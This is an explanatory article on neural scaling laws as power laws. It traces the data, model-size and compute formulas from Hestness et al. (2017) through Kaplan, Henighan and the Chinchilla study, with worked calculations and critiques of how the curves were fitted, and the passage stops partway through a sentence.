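# Neural scaling laws as power laws, from Hestness et al. (2017) to Kaplan et al. and Henighan et al. (2020)

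## What a power law in loss means, and how Hestness et al. measured it for data

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from, and the amount of computation used to train it. They are usually power laws, meaning that each time one of these quantities doubles, the network's error falls by the same percentage, at least over some range. AI companies use these formulas to predict how well a large, expensive model will perform from cheap runs with small ones.

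Four studies laid the groundwork for neural scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured the effect of more data on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues then combined data and model size in one formula. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan and colleagues added computing power for language models, and Tom Henighan and colleagues extended the work to images, video and mathematics in 2020.

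### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit the model predicts, which can be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or, in image models, a pixel value. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters in many small steps to raise the probability of what actually came next. D is the number of tokens or examples in the training set. C, the training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Its usual unit is the PF-day, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

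A network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers score it on data it has never seen. The standard score is cross-entropy, or simply the loss. It is the average surprise of the model at the token that really came next:

$$L = -\,\text{average of } \ln p(\text{true next token})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A model that gives each of 1,000 options a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. To have a loss of zero, a model would have to predict every token correctly with certainty. No model of real text can do this, because people do not write that predictably. The irreducible loss is the level that the loss approaches as scale grows without limit, and any loss above that level is the reducible loss.

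Hestness et al. (2017) measured learning curves, which plot the loss or error of many fully trained models against the size of the dataset. A training curve, by contrast, follows a single model through the steps of its training run. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, note that many researchers call both graphs learning curves.

### Why a power law makes a straight line

A power law between two quantities has the form $y = a x^{-\alpha}$. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

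$$\log y = \log a - \alpha \log x,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. With a = 1 and α = 0.5, for instance, y falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 as x goes from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000. On ordinary axes the last stretch looks like stagnation, while on logarithmic axes both steps have the same length. The constant a sets the height of the line and the exponent α its steepness, so a larger exponent means faster improvement.

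If the loss has a floor, so that $L = L_\infty + a x^{-\alpha}$, its log-log plot flattens as it nears $L_\infty$, and only the reducible loss $L - L_\infty$ follows a straight line. Fitting a straight line without subtracting the floor therefore gives too small an exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because different regimes can have different slopes.

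Statisticians also use "power law" for a heavy-tailed distribution of sizes. For example, a few cities are enormous and most are small, and a few words like "the" make up much of any text while most words are rare. Such a distribution describes how often each size occurs in one population, whereas a scaling law relates two quantities, such as dataset size and loss, across a series of separately trained models. The two may be connected. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the patterns in language run in a long tail from very common to very rare, and that larger networks capture more of the tail. He called this "pure speculation".

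### What theory predicted

Before 2017 the best-known predictions came from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behavior of a gas or a magnet from averages over its many parts. Theorists carried the method over to learning machines by averaging over all the parameter settings that fit the training examples. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, arrived at four cases this way:

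- If the labels contain no noise and exactly one parameter setting is correct, the error of a deterministic machine falls with exponent 1.
- If a whole region of settings is correct, the exponent is 2.
- If the labels are noisy, a deterministic machine improves with exponent 0.5.
- A machine that itself answers at random, according to probabilities, approaches a floor with exponent 1 when the labels are noisy.

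Hestness and colleagues explain the value 0.5 in an appendix with a simple example, a model that estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from repeated tosses. Chance deviations partly cancel out, so the typical error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, and halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

Other theoretical work derived upper bounds on the error, again mostly with exponents of 0.5 or 1. These bounds depended on strong assumptions, such as that some available model fits the data correctly, or that the examples far outnumber what the model could memorize. Large neural networks often violate the second assumption. Viering and Loog point out that a bound for the worst possible data need not resemble the learning curve for any actual dataset.

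There were also scattered measurements. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed predicting how good a classifier would become before training it on the full dataset, to avoid wasting computing time on poor candidates. According to Viering and Loog, their method used power-law fits. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs that choose between easily confused words on far more text than was usual. Hestness and colleagues later judged that those results also appear to follow a power law.

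The nearest forerunner came from Baidu, the Chinese search company where Hestness and colleagues worked. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), with Amodei as first-listed author, reports that its speech recognizer's word error rate falls "with a power law", by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. The underlying figures fit a power law a bit less neatly. Going from 120 to 1,200 hours of speech cut the error from 29.2% to 13.8%, a drop of more than half, and the next tenfold increase cut it to 8.5%, a drop of 39%. The 
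percentage drop shrinks, as one would expect if a network of fixed size (68 million parameters) starts to run short of capacity.

### How Hestness and colleagues measured it

Hestness et al. dealt with this problem by increasing the model's size along with the data. For each task, they took a network that was or had recently been the best in its field, shuffled a large dataset, and split it into shards of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, doubling over two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

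They also removed most regularization (techniques such as weight decay that restrain a network from memorizing) so that the parameter count would be the main limit on capacity. The published translation results still used dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training, but runs without it gave similar exponents. On the smallest shard, they searched over numbers of layers and layer widths for the model with the lowest validation loss. For the next shard, they projected a larger size and searched around that, usually also varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). Each point on the resulting curve represents the best model they found for that amount of data. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single runs took six weeks.

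| Task | Type of network | Measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | errors per token | 0.128 |
| Language models, words | LSTM; recurrent highway network | cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 |
| Language models, characters | recurrent highway network | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2; attention model | errors per character | about 0.30 |

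(LSTMs and highway networks are recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory along. ResNets are deep image networks. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is wrong.)

The exponents are not directly comparable, because some describe error rates and others cross-entropy. On ImageNet alone, the exponent is 0.309 for top-1 error, 0.350 for cross-entropy, and 0.488 for top-5 error, which counts a miss only if the right class is not among the model's five best guesses. Still, the cross-entropy exponent is about five times as large for images as for words, and the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

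With an exponent of $\alpha$, multiplying the data by $k$ multiplies the loss by $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving the loss takes $k = 2^{1/\alpha}$. That is 4 times the data at the theoretical exponent of 0.5, about 9 times at 0.309, and about 39,000 times at 0.0656, the more precise value for word models. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the word models covered only a 400-fold range of data, over which an exponent of 0.0656 lowers the loss by about a third. If the irreducible loss is more than half the present loss, no amount of data will halve the present loss. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up by Hestness and colleagues, projects how much data each field would need to reach set accuracy targets, and finds that language would need the most.

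None of the existing theories accounted for exponents this small. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) later presented a toy model that can produce any positive exponent. According to Viering and Loog, the shape of the model's curve depends crucially on how often each feature of the data occurs, which makes the heavy-tailed distributions a possible cause again.

### Why one translation experiment gave two exponents

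Before growing their translation models, Hestness and colleagues tried to match the theory's conditions. They kept the network size fixed, measured plain classification error and used the median of several runs. A model with 17 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.360, and one with 48 million gave 0.300. Both are below 0.5 but more than twice the 0.128 in the table.

The difference comes from a constant. A network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity and its error levels off, so for these models the authors fitted

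$$\varepsilon(D) = a D^{-\alpha} + \gamma,$$

where ε is the error and γ the level at which that particular network gets stuck. The exponent of 0.360 describes how fast the error closes in on γ. The 0.128 describes the total error, with nothing subtracted, across a series of ever larger models.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Say a model makes 50% errors now and can never get below 30%. At exponent 0.36, ten times the data shrinks the 20 points above the floor to about 9, and the total falls from 50% to 39%. A pure power law through those two totals would have an exponent of just 0.11. Larger networks have lower floors, so moving to a larger one whenever the old one levels off keeps the error falling along a longer line, though a shallow one. (Rosenfeld and colleagues later wrote both effects into one formula.)

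The same arithmetic makes every exponent in the table somewhat doubtful, because the authors fitted all those curves without a floor. If the tasks do have floors, the reducible part of the error falls faster than the table suggests. Viering and Loog mention a later study of error rates that included a floor and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7.

### Three regions of the curve

Hestness and colleagues expect a learning curve to pass through three regions over a wide enough range of data. In the first, the model can do no better than guess. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy stayed at or above the 6.9 nats of blind guessing when there were fewer than about 25 images per class. In the second, the power-law region, each additional example helps and the curve is straight on logarithmic axes. Finally, the curve should flatten at the irreducible error, which comes from ambiguity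 in the data and errors such as wrong labels.

They saw this final flattening only on toy problems. Curves for real tasks did flatten when the model was too small. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. A plateau alone therefore does not show that a task has reached its limit.

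### Better designs shift the line but do not tilt it

The most surprising result, at least for people who design networks, is that changing the architecture or the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) had little effect on the exponent. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but gained just as much from extra data. Recurrent highway networks, whose internal structure is quite different, gave nearly the same curve. In character models, replacing the standard optimizer with Adam lowered the loss by about 5% but only changed the exponent from 0.094 to 0.095. The two speech models differ considerably in design, but their exponents were 0.299 and 0.296.

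On a slope as shallow as 0.094, shifting the line down by 5% in loss lowers loss as much as training on about 1.7 times as much data. The advantage stays at 5% as the dataset grows. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the winner, provided that the small datasets are large enough to lie in the power-law region.

It is less clear whether the finding extends to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all later language models, because the study's language models were all recurrent. In conversation with Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei took the opposite view when comparing the two, saying that with an LSTM "the slope would be different". The study is also slightly inconsistent, since its main text puts the word models' exponents within 1% of 0.0656 while its appendix lists 0.070 for the highway network.

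The size of the best model also increased as a power law. For most of the word models, it grew as dataset size to the power 0.69, so the best model for ten times as much data had about five times as many parameters. The exponent was 0.57 for image networks and between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models. All of these are below 1, so the best model grew more slowly than the dataset. These exponents describe the best model size for a given dataset regardless of compute, not how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

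### How strong the evidence was

Two or three orders of magnitude is a short range for establishing a power law, and the evidence was weakest at the upper end. In several fields, results for large models trained on large shards drifted above the line, starting at about 10% of the dataset for word models and about 2% for character models. Hestness et al. attributed the drift to poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This diagnosis is reasonable but risks circularity, because only points off the line prompt more searching. The largest datasets also ran into hardware limits, most often GPU memory.

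Viering and Loog object that Hestness et al. test no rival curves and do not analyze goodness of fit. Hestness et al. do report one figure, an error under 0.6% for the fixed-size translation models. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. They concede that later work on neural networks, over many orders of magnitude of data, offers somewhat stronger support for the power law, but in 2021 they still considered it only a good candidate.

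People later disputed who discovered the pattern. Greg Diamos, a co-author of the Baidu study, says in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer* that his colleague Jesse Engel first saw it in experiments on speech models. The team then spent about a year looking for cases where it failed, according to Diamos. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he noticed the trend at Baidu after joining in late 2014 but didn't measure it precisely. He named OpenAI's paper of early 2020 as the one that "first showed it", although Hestness and colleagues had published exponents for language models in 2017.

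## One formula for model size and dataset size

The curves of Hestness and colleagues show the error of the best model found at each dataset size, so they can't be used to predict the error of other models. Finding the best model also took a great deal of computation for the largest datasets. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a single formula that predicts error from model size and dataset size.

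### A sum of two power laws and a floor

They used nine public datasets, six of images (from 5,640 pictures of textures to the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet) and three of English text (0.9 million to 100 million words). For each dataset, they repeatedly halved the training set and varied the network's size by factors of four, mainly by changing the width of its layers. They then trained a network for every combination of the two sizes, 42 to 49 per dataset. They kept all hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) fixed, so they didn't have to search for good values at large scale, but some networks may have trained with poor ones.

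The same pattern appeared everywhere. On a fixed dataset, larger networks lower the error along a power law until it levels off at a height that depends on the dataset. For a fixed network, more data lowers the error until it levels off at a height that depends on the network. Both can hold at once if each size contributes its own term:

$$\varepsilon(n, m) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c$$

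Here n is the amount of data and m is the number of parameters. The first term is the error from having too little data, the second term is the error from having too small a network, and c is the irreducible error. The level γ at which a fixed-size translation model's error levelled off in the Baidu experiments corresponds to $b\,m^{-\beta} + c$.

The sum s grows without limit at very small scale, but a real classifier does little worse than random guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore replace s with $\varepsilon_0\, s/\sqrt{s^2+\eta^2}$, which stays near the random-guess error $\varepsilon_0$ when s is large and is proportional to s when s is small. They chose this particular function purely for convenience.

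The complete formula has five or six constants to fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it only to networks with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the data, and then predicted the results of larger runs. On ImageNet, this left 20 combinations of model and dataset size for the fit. The mean relative error was 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103, the largest text dataset. These means average signed errors, so overestimates cancel underestimates and the predictions look a little more accurate than they were. The standard deviations, 4.7% and 1.7%, are a better measure of the scatter of single predictions.

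The formula also fitted well when they added layers instead of widening them, and across three image architectures and two optimizers. Extrapolation fails when the small runs perform little better than guessing, because they contain almost no information about the slope. The researchers also note that the error eventually rises again as a network grows, which a sum of falling terms cannot reproduce.

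### Language models over a wider range

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had already finished the work for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) when the Rosenfeld paper appeared. They studied far fewer kinds of data over a much wider range of sizes. Their models were transformers, networks in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones in a passage, and ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters to 1.5 billion. The training sets contained 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

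To measure the effect of model size, they trained models nearly to convergence on all of this text. To measure the effect of data, they trained one large model, with about 700 million parameters, on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. Two power laws came out:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

The constants $N_c$ = 8.8 × 10^13 parameters and $D_c$ = 5.4 × 10^13 tokens are the sizes at which the loss would reach 1 nat if the power laws held that far. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 6%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as many tokens. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that as $N$ grew, the same models' loss on other text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell with nearly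 the same exponent.

### Which parameters count

The trend in N is this clean only because Kaplan and colleagues left embedding tables out of the parameter count. These tables, which turn each token and each position into a vector, can be much larger than the rest of a small network. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, passages of 1,024 tokens and vectors of length d, the tables hold about 51,000 × d parameters, while the layers hold about 12 × (number of layers) × d². A model with 2 layers and d = 128 therefore has 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.6 million in its tables. In a model with 48 layers and d = 1,600, the tables hold only about 5% of the parameters.

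If the parameter count includes the embedding tables, a small model's size mostly reflects the size of its vocabulary, and models with different numbers of layers fall on different curves. Leaving the tables out merges the curves into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or an extreme ratio of depth to width.

For a fixed N, the shape of the network matters little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affects the loss only slightly, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the loss falls so slowly as N grows that, with an exponent of 0.076, a 3% reduction takes about 50% more parameters.

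The type of network matters more than its proportions. LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there is more context to use. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, reports that some transformer variants scale inconsistently or even get worse with size. The finding that proportions matter little is therefore about ordinary transformers.

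### A bracket and three principles

To combine the two laws, Kaplan and colleagues did not add them. They put both sizes inside a bracket:

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

They gave three principles for this choice.

1. A different tokenization should only multiply the loss by a constant. If tokens are longer, for instance, each one is harder to predict. The bracket can absorb such a factor through $N_c$ and $D_c$, which is why these two constants have no deeper meaning.
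2. With unlimited data the formula should reduce to L(N), and with an unlimited model to L(D). Dropping either term in the bracket shows that it does.
3. When D is very large, one should be able to expand the formula in whole powers of 1/D. Overfitting comes from the accidents of a particular sample, and the variance of a sample shrinks as 1/D.

A plain sum of L(N) and L(D) would also satisfy the first two principles. Only the third requires D to appear in the bracket with exponent 1, which makes the formula treat N and D differently. Kaplan et al. called this third principle "more speculative" and wrote that they would not trust it much without data. They considered the formula's fit to the data the best argument for it.

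Fitting all the runs together gave $\alpha_N$ = 0.076, $\alpha_D$ = 0.103, $N_c$ = 6.4 × 10^13 and $D_c$ = 1.8 × 10^13. For a model with 10^9 parameters, the first term in the bracket is then 64,000^0.738, or about 3,520. With unlimited data that is the whole bracket, and the loss is 3,520^0.103 = 2.32 nats. A dataset of 2.2 × 10^10 tokens adds 818 to the bracket and raises the loss to 2.37. A tenth as many tokens adds 8,182, and the loss is 2.62. The same calculation for models ten times smaller and larger gives:

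| Parameters | 2.2 × 10^9 tokens | 2.2 × 10^10 tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 10^9 | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 10^10 | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model trained had 1.5 billion parameters. Tenfold more data, from the first column to the second, lowers the loss by 0.09 nats for the smallest model in the table and 0.43 for the largest. Going from 10^9 to 10^10 parameters lowers the loss by only 0.07 nats on the smaller dataset, compared with 0.37 with unlimited data.

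### How much data a larger model needs

Dividing L(N, D) by the loss with unlimited data leaves an expression that depends only on the ratio $N^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}/D$, that is, on $N^{0.74}/D$. This expression is the penalty for having too little data. To keep the penalty at about 0.02, roughly the difference between runs that start from different random seeds, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that one needs

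$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}.$$

For 10^9 parameters this comes to about 2.3 × 10^10 tokens, nearly all the text Kaplan et al. had. A model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data. The exponent 0.74 comes from the joint fit, while the exponents of the two separate laws would give 0.80. The sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues use has a similar property. The dataset size beyond which more data hardly helps grows as a power of model size, and that power is again the ratio of the two exponents.

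Hestness and colleagues had found instead that data grew faster than model size. Their exponent of 0.69 for word models means that data grew as model size to the power 1.45. Kaplan and colleagues mention the disagreement without explaining it, but the two groups were answering different questions. Hestness's group looked for the best model size for each dataset, and with so little regularization a network could be too large for its data. Kaplan's group used 10% dropout for every model in the joint fit and stopped training once the test loss ceased to improve. In the resulting formula, a larger model always has a lower loss, however small the dataset, so there is no best size. The exponent of 0.74 describes how fast data must grow with model size to keep the loss within a fixed percentage of what the model would reach with unlimited data. This exponent could change with better regularization,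 since Kaplan's group did not adjust the dropout as they varied the model and dataset sizes.

### Sum or bracket

As both sizes grow, the loss approaches a floor in the sum but falls toward zero in the bracket. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not keep falling this way, but they saw no flattening in their range and left the floor out. The formulas also differ in how model size and dataset size interact, as the table above shows. Ten times more data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model in the sum, but by more for larger models in the bracket.

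The sum, with its floor, became the standard after the Chinchilla study of 2022 used it to divide compute between model size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, went back to the question with a published grid of 404 training runs and a grid of 134 of their own. They estimated how much the benefit of data changes with model size. A sum requires exactly zero, and they found a difference throughout the grid, mostly in the direction of the bracket. They then fitted a formula that contains the sum as a special case:

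$$L(N, D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

With k = 1, this formula reduces to the sum. On their two main grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, well below 1. For the three runs that lay farthest beyond their own grid in both directions, the mean error fell from 5.2% with the sum to 0.7% with the extra exponent. For the corresponding runs of the published grid, it fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla data and a set of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the extra exponent made little difference.

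So the bracket was at least partly right, but the speculative principle behind it looks weaker. Apart from the floor, this formula is nearly the same as one that Kaplan and colleagues rejected in a footnote because it has no expansion in whole powers of 1/D. Their principle requires β = 1, but Videau and colleagues found β between 0.33 and 0.63 in their fits on the two main grids.

The size of the floor remains uncertain after these fits. On the published grid, the estimate of E fell from 0.45 nats with the sum formula to 0.03 with the bracket formula, although both were fitted to the same runs. A small k flattens the curve much as a high floor does, and the data can't distinguish between them unless some runs get close to the floor.

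### How far to trust the fits

Kaplan and colleagues report one clear failure, a poor fit on the smallest subsets, which had about 20 million tokens. One pass through so little text takes only 40 parameter updates, and overfitting starts very early, so they suggest that such tiny datasets may belong to a different regime. The formula also has nothing like the bend that Rosenfeld and colleagues had added at small scale, and its predicted loss grows without limit as D shrinks.

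There is little evidence that a power law fits better than other curves. In an appendix, Kaplan et al. compare a power law and a logarithm with the measured L(N) and conclude that the power law is "qualitatively" much better. They give no measure of goodness of fit, an omission Viering and Loog criticized in the Baidu study. However, N ranged over about six orders of magnitude, which makes a wrong curve easier to spot.

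The fitted constants are less certain than the curve they describe. From the separate fit to the joint fit, $D_c$ fell by a factor of three, from 5.4 × 10^13 to 1.8 × 10^13, and the exponent rose from 0.095 to 0.103. Yet the two versions of L(D) differ by less than 3% between 10^8 and 10^9 tokens, because a change in one constant largely offsets a change in the other. *Skaling* shows the same offsetting between k and E, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes coefficients that remain effectively undetermined even with perfect data.

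That makes the details of the fitting procedure important, and many papers omit them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which give a quantified law. Only 28 describe how they fitted their curves, and 19 provide analysis code. Kaplan et al. (2020) is among those that do not specify the fitting method, the measure of error or the starting values.

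Li and colleagues also trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They refitted the sum to these runs and to two existing sets, changing one decision at a time. The law changed dramatically when they used one learning rate for all models instead of tuning it, and when they dropped the largest models. In one of the existing sets, leaving the embedding parameters out of N produced laws that diverged further as scale increased. The starting values of the search also mattered, because the fitting procedure can get stuck at many different local optima.

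When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan et al.'s formula, it consistently implied that the best number of training examples was one. This absurd result may come from a mistake in the fitting rather than from the formula itself. Their survey prints the formula with both fractions upside down, and when that version is fitted so that loss falls with scale, a huge model can make up for having almost no data. If their code contained the same mistake, that would explain the result. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the difficulty partly to how little Kaplan et al. reported.

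A more thorough search for the best fit does not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the sum to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread came from imperfect searches, since the usual procedure had missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of 75.

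Such factors are compatible with the small errors that Rosenfeld and colleagues reported. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared predicted and actual error at a given size, whereas Mlodozeniec and Frei compared the compute needed to reach a given loss. When the curve is shallow, a small error in the loss corresponds to a large error in the compute or model size needed to reach it. At an exponent of 0.076, a 5% error in the loss corresponds to an error of a factor of 1.9 in model size.

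## How to divide compute between model size and data, and why the answer changed

A company planning a large training run usually knows its compute budget and has to decide how to divide it between model size and data. A bigger model needs more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that models sized by this rule were much too large for their training data.

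### What a training run costs

For each token, a transformer multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much work again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot N \cdot (\text{tokens processed})$$

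A model with 10^9 parameters that trains on 2 × 10^10 tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1.4 PF-days.

This estimate leaves out the last layer, which turns the network's final vector into a probability for each possible token. That omission turned out to matter a great deal. Like the embedding tables, the last layer is minor in a large model, but in one with 2 layers and vectors of length 128 it takes 16 times as much compute as everything the estimate includes.

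### Why training should stop early

Kaplan and colleagues did not base their rule on the formula for model size and dataset size. They used a formula for training curves, fitted to runs with enough data that overfitting played no part:

$$L(N, S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

$S$ is the number of training steps, $N_c$ is 6.5 × 10^13 parameters and $S_c$ is 2,100 steps. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the excess loss that further training would remove. For a model with 10^9 parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats, and the second is 0.31 nats after 10,000 steps and 0.05 nats after 100,000.

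The number of steps also depends on the batch size. Beyond the critical batch size, larger batches waste compute without saving many steps. Most runs used the same batch of about 524,000 tokens, so the researchers converted the step counts and compute to what an efficient batch would have needed.

Each step processes B tokens, so C = 6NBS and S = C/(6NB). Substituting this for S leaves a loss that depends only on N when compute is fixed. A model that is 1% larger gets 1% fewer steps, which lowers the first term by 0.077% and raises the second by 0.76%. The best size is where these changes cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

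$$0.077\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} = 0.76\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

(B is the critical batch size, which depends on the loss. At the minimum the loss does not change with N, so this dependence drops out.) The second term is then 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10%. Training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. For the model with 10^9 parameters, that happens after roughly 14,000 steps. Reaching the same loss by training a smaller model to within 2% of convergence takes nearly three times as much compute.

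The same formula shows how everything grows. Along the line of best runs, N is proportional to $L^{-1/0.077}$ and S to $L^{-1/0.76}$, while the critical batch size grows as $L^{-1/0.21}$. Multiplying the three gives C proportional to about $L^{-19}$, so the loss should fall as $C^{-0.052}$ and the best model size should grow as $C^{0.68}$. Reading the best runs directly off the data gave similar exponents:

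$$L \propto C^{-0.050} \qquad N \propto C^{0.73} \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Nearly all the growth in data goes into larger batches, and the number of steps grows only as $C^{0.03}$, or perhaps not at all.

For a fixed compute budget, loss changes slowly near the best model size, so small biases in the measured losses can move the apparent best size a long way. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

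In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues cite the scaling study by Kaplan et al. to explain why they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. Under the fitted rule, the best model size for that much compute would have been even larger, roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters depending on the batch size.

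The rule also seemed to hold outside language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found exponents for N between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video, combinations of text and images, and mathematics problems. They took 0.7 as typical, so data should grow only as about $N^{0.4}$. They did not correct for the critical batch size. The rule eventually leads to far fewer tokens than parameters, and they warned that none of their compute-optimal runs had reached that point.

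### Two laws that cross

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold at large scale. If training never repeats a token, data grows only as about $C^{0.26}$ under their compute rule. By the data law, the loss can then fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$. The compute law predicts a faster fall, as $C^{-0.050}$, so at some point it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

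Kaplan et al. put the crossing near 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and said these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. That range seems fair, because the paper gives two estimates of the tokens used at 1 PF-day, 2 × 10^10 and 4 × 10^10, based on different assumptions about batch size. With the rounded constants, the lower estimate puts the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days and the higher one at about 10^5.

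Presumably, at least one of the laws breaks down before that point. The researchers also conjectured, more boldly, that the crossing marks where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, 1.7 nats, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, or its irreducible loss.

Henighan and colleagues studied the same inconsistency in models of small images and explained it differently. Larger models learn more from each token, which is why the compute law falls so steeply. But the data law describes the most that any model can learn from one pass through a given amount of data. As models approach that limit, making them larger stops speeding up learning, and the compute curve has to bend toward the data law. On their account, the crossing marks the point where a larger share of the compute should go to data, and it gives little information about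 the entropy of language.

### Chinchilla

That shift was already due at much smaller scales. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained each model size for several different lengths and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as $C^{0.50}$.
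- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and located the size with the lowest loss. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
- They fitted a sum of two power laws and a floor to all the runs, and calculated the best division from it. This gave 0.46.

Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, while the new rule gives a model about 10 times as large and about 10 times as much data.

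To test this, the DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every benchmark. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fitted exponents because it doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve to large models.

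Rosenfeld and colleagues had already derived an efficiency rule from the same kind of sum in 2019. They noted that training cost is proportional to model size times dataset size if the number of passes through the data is fixed, and they minimized this product while holding the error constant. With a model term $A/N^{\alpha}$ and a data term $B/D^{\beta}$, the solution is

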